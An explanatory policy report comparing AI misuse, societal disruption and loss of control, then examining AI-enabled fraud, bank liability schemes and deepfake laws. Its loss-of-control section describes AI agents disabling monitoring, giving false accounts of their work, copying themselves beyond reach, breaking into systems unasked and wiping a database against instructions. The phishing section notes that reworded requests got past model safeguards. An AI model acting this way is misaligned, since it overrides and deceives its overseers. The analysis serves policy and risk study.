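# Policy on AI misuse and societal disruption, and how it differs from policy on loss of control

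## What separates misuse, societal disruption and loss of control?

Lawmakers often discuss AI misuse, societal disruption and loss of control together. Misuse means that people use AI systems to defraud, deceive or attack others. Societal disruption can come from ordinary, lawful use of the same systems, which can put people out of work and unsettle schools and private life. Loss of control would mean that an AI system acts in ways that nobody directed and nobody can stop. The debates run together partly because the same software can lead to all three problems. But the source of the harm differs, so a rule that works well against criminals may do nothing for workers who have lost their jobs.

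### Models, weights, agents and safeguards

An AI model is a program that has learned from examples, rather than from hand-written rules, how to produce text, images, computer code or other output. Engineers run a very large amount of data through a network of connected nodes, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of each connection, called a weight, until the output improves. The finished model is for practical purposes a large file of weights. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review commissioned by governments, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once the file exists, copying it costs almost nothing.

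So it matters who holds a model's weights. Some developers keep the weights private and let customers reach the model over the internet, which is how most people use a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time). Others publish the weights, so anyone can run and alter the resulting open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it.

An agent is an AI system that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person still has to act on it, whereas an agent can act itself. Safeguards are measures that a model's developer, or the company that provides access to the model, takes to stop harmful use. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what customers do and closing accounts.

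### One hospital, three harms

Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's network and copy the patient records, then demands a ransom for them. This is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to harm others or commit a crime. The agent has not malfunctioned, since it did what its user asked. The failure lies in the protections that should have stopped the criminal, including the model's safeguards, the hospital's security and the threat of arrest.

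Suppose a billing company gives the same agent the job of matching unpaid invoices to payments. Some of the figures are behind the hospital's login page, so the agent tries passwords until one works, then copies the records it needs and many it doesn't. Nobody asked for this or wanted it, and both the system and the company's supervision of it have failed. But this may not yet be loss of control, which in the strict sense means that an AI system is acting outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain control. If the company notices and switches the agent off, the incident is an alarming fault. It meets the strict definition if the agent has copied itself to servers that the company cannot reach or shut down.

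In the last version, the hospital buys a lawful AI system to handle its records and lays off its records clerks. The system works as advertised, and nobody meant the clerks any harm. One hospital's layoffs are ordinary business. They become societal disruption (harm to work, institutions or relationships from widespread, mostly lawful use of AI, with no attacker needed) when hospitals everywhere do the same and the jobs the clerks would have moved to disappear too. Any failure here is in the labour market and the public institutions that would normally absorb the clerks.

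The cases differ in who or what causes the harm, whether anyone intends it, and what has failed. On the last point, Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes between models that cause harm by succeeding at something people do not want and models that cause harm by failing at something they do want. A more reliable agent would have spared the hospital the billing company's mistake, but it would also have been more useful to the criminal.

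These criteria sort many risks, but not all. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,612 descriptions of AI risks from 65 existing classifications and coded each by cause and intent. Humans caused the harm in 39% of the descriptions and AI systems in 41%; the rest were ambiguous or named another cause. The harm was intentional in 34%, unintentional in 35% and of unclear intent in 31%. The team coded each risk as its source presented it, so the figures describe how people write about AI risk, not how often each harm happens. Still, if nearly a third of the descriptions leave intent unclear, any policy that classifies risks by intent will leave many cases unclassified.

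### From misuse and accident to the current lists

For some years, most discussion of AI risk used two categories, misuse and accident. Misuse meant that a person did something unethical with AI, and accident meant that an AI system behaved in a way its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that these categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so steer policy towards punishing the culprit or fixing the system. They added a third category, structure, for harm that comes from the way a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives. Their example is the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which, on one prominent reading that historians still dispute, helped to bring on the First World War and widen it. If that reading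 is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they were running as intended and nobody was misusing them.

The useful part of the argument is its test of whether the risk would fall much if one person behaved differently. It would if that person were the criminal in a case of misuse or the careless engineer in an accident, but a structural risk would hardly change. If one hospital manager had refused to replace the clerks, the neighbouring hospitals would still have replaced theirs, and the manager would have come under pressure to match their costs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the displacement of workers as an example of structural harm.

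Real events fit badly into a single category. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors'. The death was an accident, but negligence and commercial pressure had a good deal to do with it. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* raised the same difficulty. One placed negligent disasters between accident and misuse, while the AI researcher Rohin Shah noted that the Boeing 737 MAX disasters count as accidents even though people blame Boeing for them.

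Bengio and colleagues keep the three-way division but rename the categories. Malicious use covers crime and AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy. They note that the European Union uses "systemic" differently, which can confuse readers who compare the two.

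The EU's use of "systemic" comes from its AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, that is meant to help companies comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the chairs who led the drafting assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies. For these models, "systemic" refers to the scale of the harm, whatever its cause. The chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The code therefore treats a lone terrorist's use of a pathogen as a systemic risk, while Bengio and colleagues classify it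 as malicious use.

The table applies the 2019 categories, the 2026 categories and the EU's four specified risks to the hospital, and adds a phone scam for comparison.

| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Bengio and colleagues | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal sends an agent into the hospital's records | Misuse | Malicious use | Cyber offence, if the attack is large and sophisticated |
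| An agent breaks in unasked and its operator stops it within the hour | Accident | Malfunction (reliability) | Loss of control, on a literal reading |
| An agent breaks in unasked and nobody can stop it | Accident | Malfunction (loss of control) | Loss of control |
| The hospital's clerks lose their jobs | Structure | Systemic risk | None of the four |
| A swindler clones a voice to rob one pensioner | Misuse | Malicious use | None of the four |

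The EU scheme still leaves some room for cases like those of the clerks and the pensioner. Signatories also draw up a list of further risks, and the drafters' examples include economic security, public mental health and sexual images made without consent. But a risk on that list counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, so fraud committed with an older, cheaper model probably falls outside.

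Definitions of loss of control disagree more sharply about an agent that its operator stops within the hour. The EU Code defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and the 2025 edition of the safety report has a very similar definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) applies the EU and safety report definitions to a real event, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The EU definition arguably covers the event, because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but the safety report's definition does not, because people regained control easily.

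Their own proposal distinguishes three degrees. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They place the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government risk assessment. The scale is meant to measure severity and persistence separately, but they used one estimate of economic damage for both. Only 12 of the 40 scenarios they found were concrete enough for such an estimate, so the boundaries are rough, as they acknowledge. The vocabulary is still helpful because it classes the hospital's short-lived intruder as a deviation, separate from a system that no one can switch off. For comparing policies, the strict definition of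 loss of control seems better, since the looser wording covers almost any fault in which an agent ignores an instruction.

### Active and passive loss of control

People can lose control of an AI system in two different ways. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes active loss of control as a system behaving in ways that undermine human control. It might disable the software that monitors it, or give false accounts of what it has done. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for this: the system has the capabilities, it has a propensity to use them against its overseers, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The propensity could arise by accident in training, but someone could also build or instruct a system to escape control, which would be both misuse and loss of control.

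Engineers often call the unintended version misalignment, meaning that a system pursues objectives its developers did not intend. Misalignment is still distinct from loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that strong enough safety measures might keep even a misaligned system under control.

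In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to check, or they trust a system so much that they stop checking. The system does not resist them. In the hospital example, suppose an AI system now assigns beds. In the first year the doctors review every assignment. By the fifth they review none, the staff who used to do the job have left, and when the assignments start to go wrong nobody can explain why or run the wards without the system. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study that offers some early evidence for the first step of this process. After several months of working with AI, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided, though they were still far from being unable to intervene.

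Researchers disagree about how to classify passive loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts it as loss of control, alongside the active kind. Bengio and colleagues cover only active scenarios in their chapter on loss of control and discuss part of the passive kind under risks to human autonomy, which are systemic risks. Uuk and colleagues leave the passive kind out of their review of the evidence. The disagreement is understandable because the bed-assignment story has the causes of societal disruption (lawful use, no attacker, no AI system acting against human control) and the outcome of loss of control.

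*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) would go further and redraw the boundary. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. By this definition, the laid-off clerks have lost some control over their lives. That seems true, and it is a fair criticism of writers who worry about control over machines and forget what people wanted the control for. But the definition is too broad to be useful for sorting policies. The paper itself accepts that loss of control in this sense existed long before AI.

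### Four points at which policy can act

Policy can apply while a developer builds a model, when the developer releases it, and while people use it. It can also protect the people the model may harm.

During development, a company can train its model to refuse requests for help with break-ins, and can test whether the model exceeds its instructions. Refusals address the case of the criminal, and tests address that of the billing company's agent, but neither helps the clerks. Some researchers propose that developers favour systems that create new tasks for workers, but Bengio and colleagues caution that it is often hard to tell in advance whether a system will replace workers or assist them.

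Release is the decision about who gets the model and in what form. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can add safeguards later or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, and users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it.

At the point of use, the provider can watch for suspicious activity and close the criminal's account. Stix and colleagues recommend that businesses deploying agents give each one only the permissions its task requires. A billing agent with no permission to log in to other organisations' systems would have had far less opportunity to enter the hospital's. In the clerks' case, employment law applies at this stage, for example through rules on how an employer introduces the system.

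Protecting the people harmed depends least on knowledge of the model. Strong passwords and offline backups help the hospital whether a criminal sent the intruder or nobody did. The clerks need income and a route to other work, which no security measure provides. People disagree about whether differences like this justify separate policies for loss of control. The EU Code asks signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life, from development through release to monitoring in use. But its commitments apply to the companies that provide the models, and it leaves the hospital's defences and the clerks' wages to other laws.

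## How does AI change fraud, and which rules reduce it?

A fraudster has to choose a victim, make contact, win trust, take a payment and move the money out of reach. AI has made the first three steps much cheaper. It has changed the last two less, because the money still has to pass through a bank, a payment firm or a cryptocurrency exchange. Rules that act on the payment therefore work whether or not the criminal used AI, and they have the best evidence of reducing fraud.

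### What AI makes cheaper at each step

Scam messages tailored to the recipient work better than generic ones, but a person used to have to research each target, so criminals mostly did this only for rich people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI tool that searches the web for a named person and writes a profile, usually after reading two to five sources. In the paper's trial, the profile was accurate and useful for 88% of the people and inaccurate for 4%.

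AI also makes it cheaper for the gang to contact people, since a language model can write fluent messages in many languages for almost nothing. Or the teacher may make the first contact, by clicking on an advertisement with a fake video of a celebrity recommending the scheme.

In a romance-baiting scam, the swindler builds an online relationship over weeks and then proposes an investment. Winning the victim's trust has taken the most labour. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, traces much cryptocurrency investment fraud to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to write the messages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) identifies the trust-building conversations as the part most open to automation. In its week-long blinded comparison, people complied with a request from an AI agent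 46% of the time, compared with 18% for human operators. If that result holds outside the laboratory, criminal groups will need far fewer people to write messages.

When the teacher comes to pay, AI mainly helps the gang create a convincing company website or a trading app that displays false profits. She still has to send the money, which the gang then passes through mule accounts, which receive and forward stolen funds, or turns into cryptocurrency. Forged documents and faces can help the gang open mule accounts, but each account still takes some effort to get, and a bank can freeze it.

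### Experiments on phishing and cloned voices

Phishers send messages to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving up a password, and spear phishers tailor the message to its target. As recently as 2023, experts were clearly better at spear phishing than AI. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), 19–28% of recipients clicked on generic phishing emails, 30–44% on emails written by the language model GPT, and 69–79% on emails that followed an expert method.

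A year later, AI phishing emails did as well as those written by human experts. For the 2024 trial, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. A generic phishing email got clicks from 12% of the people who received it. Emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails each got clicks from 54%, and AI emails that a person had checked and adjusted got clicks from 56%.

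The difference between 12% and 54% is too large to be due to chance. The tie between the AI and the experts is weaker evidence that they are equally good, because each group had about 25 people, and a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored a message to each person. Experts might have done better with an hour to work on each target. Newer models might also do better, since the trial used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now more than two years old. Simply rewording requests got past these models' safeguards, and they never refused to research a target. AI companies can ban the accounts of people who use their models for fraud, but a gang can switch to an open-weight model.

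A much larger experiment had similar results. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) used only email addresses to find personal information about their owners, then tested the resulting messages on 7,700 people. Personalised messages nearly tripled the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each, according to Phishing Tackle, a security-training company. At that price, a gang could send 100,000 personalised messages for about $3,000.

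Details about a person's work can make a phishing email more or less convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 US workers to judge AI-written phishing emails that used four levels of information, from the name of the workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. The odds that a worker would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious, as did a request through an unusual channel. The workers knew that every message was fake, so their answers are better evidence of what makes a message plausible than of how often people fall for one.

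Cloned voices are harder to detect. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), listeners who heard a clone and the real speaker judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. Another group heard single recordings, half of them clones, and identified a clone as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The listeners didn't know the speakers. A grandmother knows her grandson's voice much better, but she may be hearing it over a poor phone line while he seems to be in trouble.

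The same technology can also help defenders. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, far too few to estimate how much legitimate mail a provider would wrongly block.

None of these experiments measures financial losses. A click is an early step in a fraud, and researchers cannot ethically continue until someone loses money. The only data on losses come from the records of victims, police and banks.

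### What the loss figures can and cannot show

People reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025, 26% more than the year before, in just over a million complaints. About 22,000 of those complaints were labeled "AI related", and they accounted for $893 million, or 4%, of the losses. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses.

The FBI's AI label means only that a complaint refers to AI, so the 4% is not AI's share of fraud. Victims who never suspected that a chatbot wrote the messages will not mention one, and the FBI says many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The label may also cover fraud committed without AI, since a complaint about fake shares in an AI company would seem to qualify even if a person wrote the pitch. The bureau's tables for older victims have no figures under the label for 2023 or 2024, so they cannot show a trend. Even a perfect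 count of scams that used AI would not show how many would have succeeded without it.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, allowed for unreported crime and estimated total US losses at $148 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its total and its $6.3 billion estimate for AI-enabled fraud are both about seven times the FBI's figures, so the AI estimate still seems to have every weakness of the label.

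British figures come mainly from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts payment fraud in 2025 at £1.28 billion, up 4%. That total includes payments the customer didn't authorise, such as those made with a stolen card. Losses from authorised push payment scams, in which criminals deceive people into sending them money, rose 19% to £576.4 million, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. Ruth Ray of UK Finance told FStech that AI helps fraudsters polish their messages and quickly build legitimate-looking websites. Her account is reasonable, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much of the 19% rise AI caused.

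### Checks on calls, names and payments

Telephone rules are meant to stop scams at the call itself. Since 2021, phone companies in the United States have had to digitally sign calls on their internet-based networks so that the receiving company can check whether the caller has a right to use the number displayed. This makes it harder to pose as a bank by displaying its number, but it doesn't stop scammers from using a cloned voice on a number they have legitimately rented.

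Identity checks apply to bank accounts as well. When someone in the UK sets up a payment, a service called Confirmation of Payee compares the name they typed with the name on the receiving account. A mismatch may alert a customer who wrongly thinks she is paying her builder. The check helps the retired teacher less, because the swindler can explain the mismatch in advance or give her the mule's real name.

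Delaying a suspicious payment gives the victim time to discover the fraud. Since October 2024, UK law has let a bank hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and needs time to investigate. If a scammer impersonates a woman's grandson, a day is long enough for her to call him on his usual number. A delay may achieve little if the scammer has spent three months persuading a victim that her bank is trying to keep her from a fortune.

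It is hard to say how much each of these measures contributes, because UK banks strengthened monitoring, warnings and payment holds over the same period.

### Why liability changes what a bank does

Suppose a hypothetical bank handles 1 million payments, of which 200 are scams averaging £2,000, so its customers lose £400,000. Checking the riskiest 1% of payments costs £50,000 (10,000 checks at £5 each) and prevents 40% of the losses, or £160,000. The bank and its customers together gain £110,000, but whether the bank makes the checks depends on how much of the loss it has to bear.

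| Bank's share of losses | Cost of checks | Losses the bank avoids | Result for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £50,000 | £0 | £50,000 worse off |
| Half | £50,000 | £80,000 | £30,000 better off |
| All | £50,000 | £160,000 | £110,000 better off |

A bank with no liability for fraud losses pays for the checks while its customers get the benefit, so it won't make them unless it fears for its reputation. A bank that bears half the losses saves more than the checks cost, and it would break even bearing about 31%. Half liability can still be too little to make a bank run worthwhile checks. If the checks cost £9 each, they would cost £90,000 in total and prevent £160,000 of losses, but a bank bearing half the losses would save only £80,000 and would not make them.

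The UK has tried something close to the middle row. Under an earlier voluntary code, member firms refunded 68% of what their customers lost to authorised-payment scams in 2023. Firms outside the code refunded 17%, excluding one bank that had its own guarantee. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. Making receiving firms pay was the bigger change, because they had generally paid nothing before.

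The fullest assessment is Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. In the scheme's first year, the value of authorised-payment scams over the main instant-payment network was about 21%, or £73 million a year, below its 2023 level. The share of losses that firms refunded, including on claims outside the scheme, rose from 54% to 65%. For claims within the scheme, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of their money, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026.

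UK Finance's 19% rise and Frontier Economics' 21% fall may differ because they count scams at different times. UK Finance counts a scam when the firm closes the claim, and Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims in the 2025 figures are probably for payments made before the scheme began. Because of this delay, nobody can yet say whether investment scams have fallen.

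The scheme seems likely to have caused a good part of the fall, though it applied to every firm at once, so there is no untouched group for comparison. The best evidence is the pattern across firms. The rate fell by between 52% and 94% at the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size, and by at most 23% at the five that had received the least. The worked example predicts this pattern, since the worst firms had the most to lose, but some of it would be expected anyway, because firms with an unusually bad year tend to drift back towards the average. The firms also told Frontier that the scheme had motivated or sped up their new controls. Publishing a ranking of the banks, which the regulator began a year earlier, did much less. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with their rivals but did not treat them as a main reason to invest.

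Some of the fraud probably moved to international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the scheme does not cover. Losses from international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period, although that rise began before the scheme and partly reflects the growth of cryptocurrency. Firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. If the scheme caused the whole rise in international scams, and if scams that take longer to come to light fell in line with the rest, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the true figure is positive, because AI and the growth of online payments would otherwise have pushed fraud up. That is plausible, though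 Frontier could not quantify this effect.

### Careless customers and blocked payments

Banks have long objected that people who expect a refund will stop being careful, or will invent scams to claim one. To account for this, the UK scheme lets a firm refuse to refund a customer who ignored warnings or otherwise took too little care, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The firm can also deduct up to £100 from a claim.

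There is little sign so far that refunds make customers careless. Firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of care over the first 18 months, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, and the share has since gradually fallen. This evidence is limited, because firms told Frontier Economics that the standard of care is hard to use even when they think a customer was reckless. Proven false claims came to 0.5% by value, though a few firms suspect more than they can prove. A January 2025 survey provides stronger evidence. It found that only 24% of consumers knew the scheme existed, and a refund can't make people careless if they have never heard of it. But such low awareness also means that the objection hasn't been properly tested, and the answer could change as more people learn about the scheme.

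The other objection is that banks with money at stake will obstruct honest customers. In the worked example, at most 200 of the 10,000 checks can involve scams, so at least 98% affect honest customers. If the time and worry of each check are worth more than about £11 to an honest customer, the £110,000 gain disappears. The bank would still make the checks, because the customer's trouble doesn't reduce its profit unless the customer is annoyed enough to leave.

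Frontier Economics found more friction, mostly on payments that banks consider risky, such as those abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. It found no clear sign that people were using instant payments less, and the number of these payments kept growing. This rules out a large general deterrent, but a small number of people could still have been seriously harmed, since a family that loses a house because its deposit arrived two days late would barely affect a national total.

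### Telecoms, platforms and scam advertisements

The UK scheme puts the cost of scams on payment firms, but 66% of authorised-payment cases in 2025 started online and 17% through telecoms networks, according to a UK Finance text in nocash.ro's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion* (2026). The online cases tend to be smaller than other cases, and caused just over 30% of the losses, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. Better policing of platforms could therefore protect many people without preventing most of the losses, which come through other channels.

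Platforms also have less incentive than banks to prevent fraud. A platform earns money from an advertisement even if it is a scam, so checking means paying staff to find scams and then losing the advertisers who placed them.

Singapore, Australia and the EU have each extended responsibility beyond the banks. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, assigns losses in a fixed order. If the bank failed in a listed duty, such as sending real-time alerts, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block certain fraudulent text messages, the phone company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss. This gives firms a clear standard, but a firm that has met every listed duty has no further financial reason to reduce fraud. The framework also covers only phishing that leads to payments the customer did not authorise, so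 the retired teacher, who sent the money herself, would get nothing.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, lets the government place duties on whole industries, starting with banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms. Companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, and they face large fines if they don't. A victim can seek compensation from a company that broke its duties but, unlike in the UK, has no automatic right to a refund. The framework covers more of the companies involved in a scam than the UK's refund rule does, but a victim may have to show which of them fell short.

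The EU's approach comes closer to the worked example. Under a deal on payment rules that EU negotiators reached in November 2025, a bank that refunds a victim can recover the money from an online platform if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The rule's effect will depend largely on what counts as knowing about the content.

The EU can also act on the advertisements directly through the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram were shown billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to make it look as if public figures had profited from an investment. In the Commission's preliminary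 view, Meta did not properly assess this risk, failed to introduce measures to detect fake accounts that posted such advertisements in bulk, and gave users inadequate tools for reporting them.

The Commission suggests that Meta verify its advertisers' identities and exchange warnings about suspicious content with banks and other trusted parties. Verification looks more promising against AI fraud because it does not depend on anyone spotting a fake video. A gang that can produce a thousand new videos overnight would find it harder to set up a thousand verified companies. Mandatory labels on deepfakes would add little, since fraudsters will not apply them.

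Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Meta can still inspect the file and reply. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

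## What can be done about deepfakes and AI-made persuasion?

Rules against fraud work best when they target the payment, but many deepfakes do harm without one. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered to show a real person doing something they never did. If a boy passes round a fake nude of a classmate, it hurts her even when everyone knows it is fake. A fake recording of a politician does damage mainly when people believe it. A chatbot that argues for a policy may not depict anyone, and it can change minds even when it discloses that it is a machine. A label saying "made with AI" therefore doesn't help the girl, though it may help the politician. Experiments are needed to find out whether it makes the chatbot less persuasive.

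### Sexual images made without consent

The victims of deepfake pornography are mostly women and girls. In a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, Umbach and colleagues (2024) found that 2.2% reported being victims. That figure may be too low, because people can't report images they don't know about and the tools have since become much easier to use. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the harm is well documented but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited.

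In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. Since 19 May 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also enforced the Act's rules for platforms that host users' content. Platforms must remove such an image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request or face penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). Civil-liberties groups object that platforms can be penalized for leaving an image up but not for wrongly removing one. A small site with two days to decide will probably delete an image rather than risk a penalty, and someone could exploit that to get lawful material removed.

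UK law applies earlier. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* explains that creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking for one, has been a crime since February 2026, when ministers brought the provision into force after the Grok scandal described below. Since 29 June, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has also made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to make or supply a program or service that a reasonable person would consider to be for generating intimate images.

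| | US TAKE IT DOWN Act | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a fake image of an adult | Not covered unless someone publishes it or threatens to | Crime |
| Publishing it | Crime | Crime |
| Platform's removal duty | 48 hours, with known identical copies | 48 hours, with copies that are substantially the same |
| Supplying a "nudification" tool | Not covered | Crime |

The difference over copies matters because a cropped picture is no longer identical to the original. The tool offence is easy to apply to an app that advertises itself as removing clothes. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) says that the offence covers such tools even if some of their users have consent. The offence is harder to apply to a general image generator that can undress people but also do many other things. A supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual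 images, so the Act at least gives general-purpose companies a reason to build good filters.

Enforcement has begun, but on a small scale. The first person convicted under the US Act, James Strahler of Ohio, received 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Probably little of that sentence was for the new offence, which carries at most two years when the victim is an adult. Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 AI models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty*, so losing access to any one of them would have done little to slow him down.

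The authorities have also seized two websites that distributed deepfake pornography, and the FTC has written to 12 nudification companies, as the campaign group NCOSE reports in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. Pressure on the companies that serve these sites might achieve more, because a nudification site can change its name quickly but still needs a host and a way to take payment. The publication Indicator examined 85 nudification sites in 2025 and found that 62 relied on Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery. The EU is also banning nudification apps from December 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

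### What happened after the Grok scandal

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. In late 2025 users found that they could publicly ask it to undress the people in other users' photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted over 11 days and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in that time, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not look at the requests, so it could not estimate how many of the people shown had consented. Even so, X made nudification available to everyone with an account, when people previously had to seek out a specialised app.

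By mid-January, X had promised that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal (IT Brief UK, *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk*, 2026). Five months later, the platform was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026).

Regulators moved quickly at first. Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. In February, French authorities searched X's Paris offices and Britain's data regulator began its own inquiry, according to Security Boulevard's *French Police Raid X Paris Office, Summon Musk Over Grok Deepfakes* (2026). But Ofcom's investigation was still open in mid-October, with no provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into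 X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after getting X to fix an unrelated fault in its age checks. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, so it has good reason to build a careful case, but this has left victims waiting nine months.

The scandal also exposed a gap in the Act. The Act covers Grok on X because users there share the images with one another. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) explains that it does not cover a chatbot that people use alone, if the chatbot does not search the web or produce pornography. Ministers now have the power to close the gap, but they still have to write the rules.

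Finding culprits has been harder in Britain than in the United States. British police have failed to identify suspects in several cases, and victims report that X left requests for information unanswered, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026). Court Watch's *FBI got Grok to hand over prompts used to create nonconsensual porn* describes how the FBI obtained a search warrant for the prompts of a man accused of making more than 200 sexual videos of a woman he knew. Even when records that identify a user exist, police in another country may be unable to get them.

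Fines are also hard to enforce abroad. Griffiths (2026), writing to a parliamentary committee for Ofcom in *Online Safety Act*, explained that it is hard to collect money from sites with no UK assets, and that Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a site merely because it hasn't paid. The MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. If she wins, the order would apply before an image is made, unlike removal rules.

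### Watermarks, provenance data and detectors

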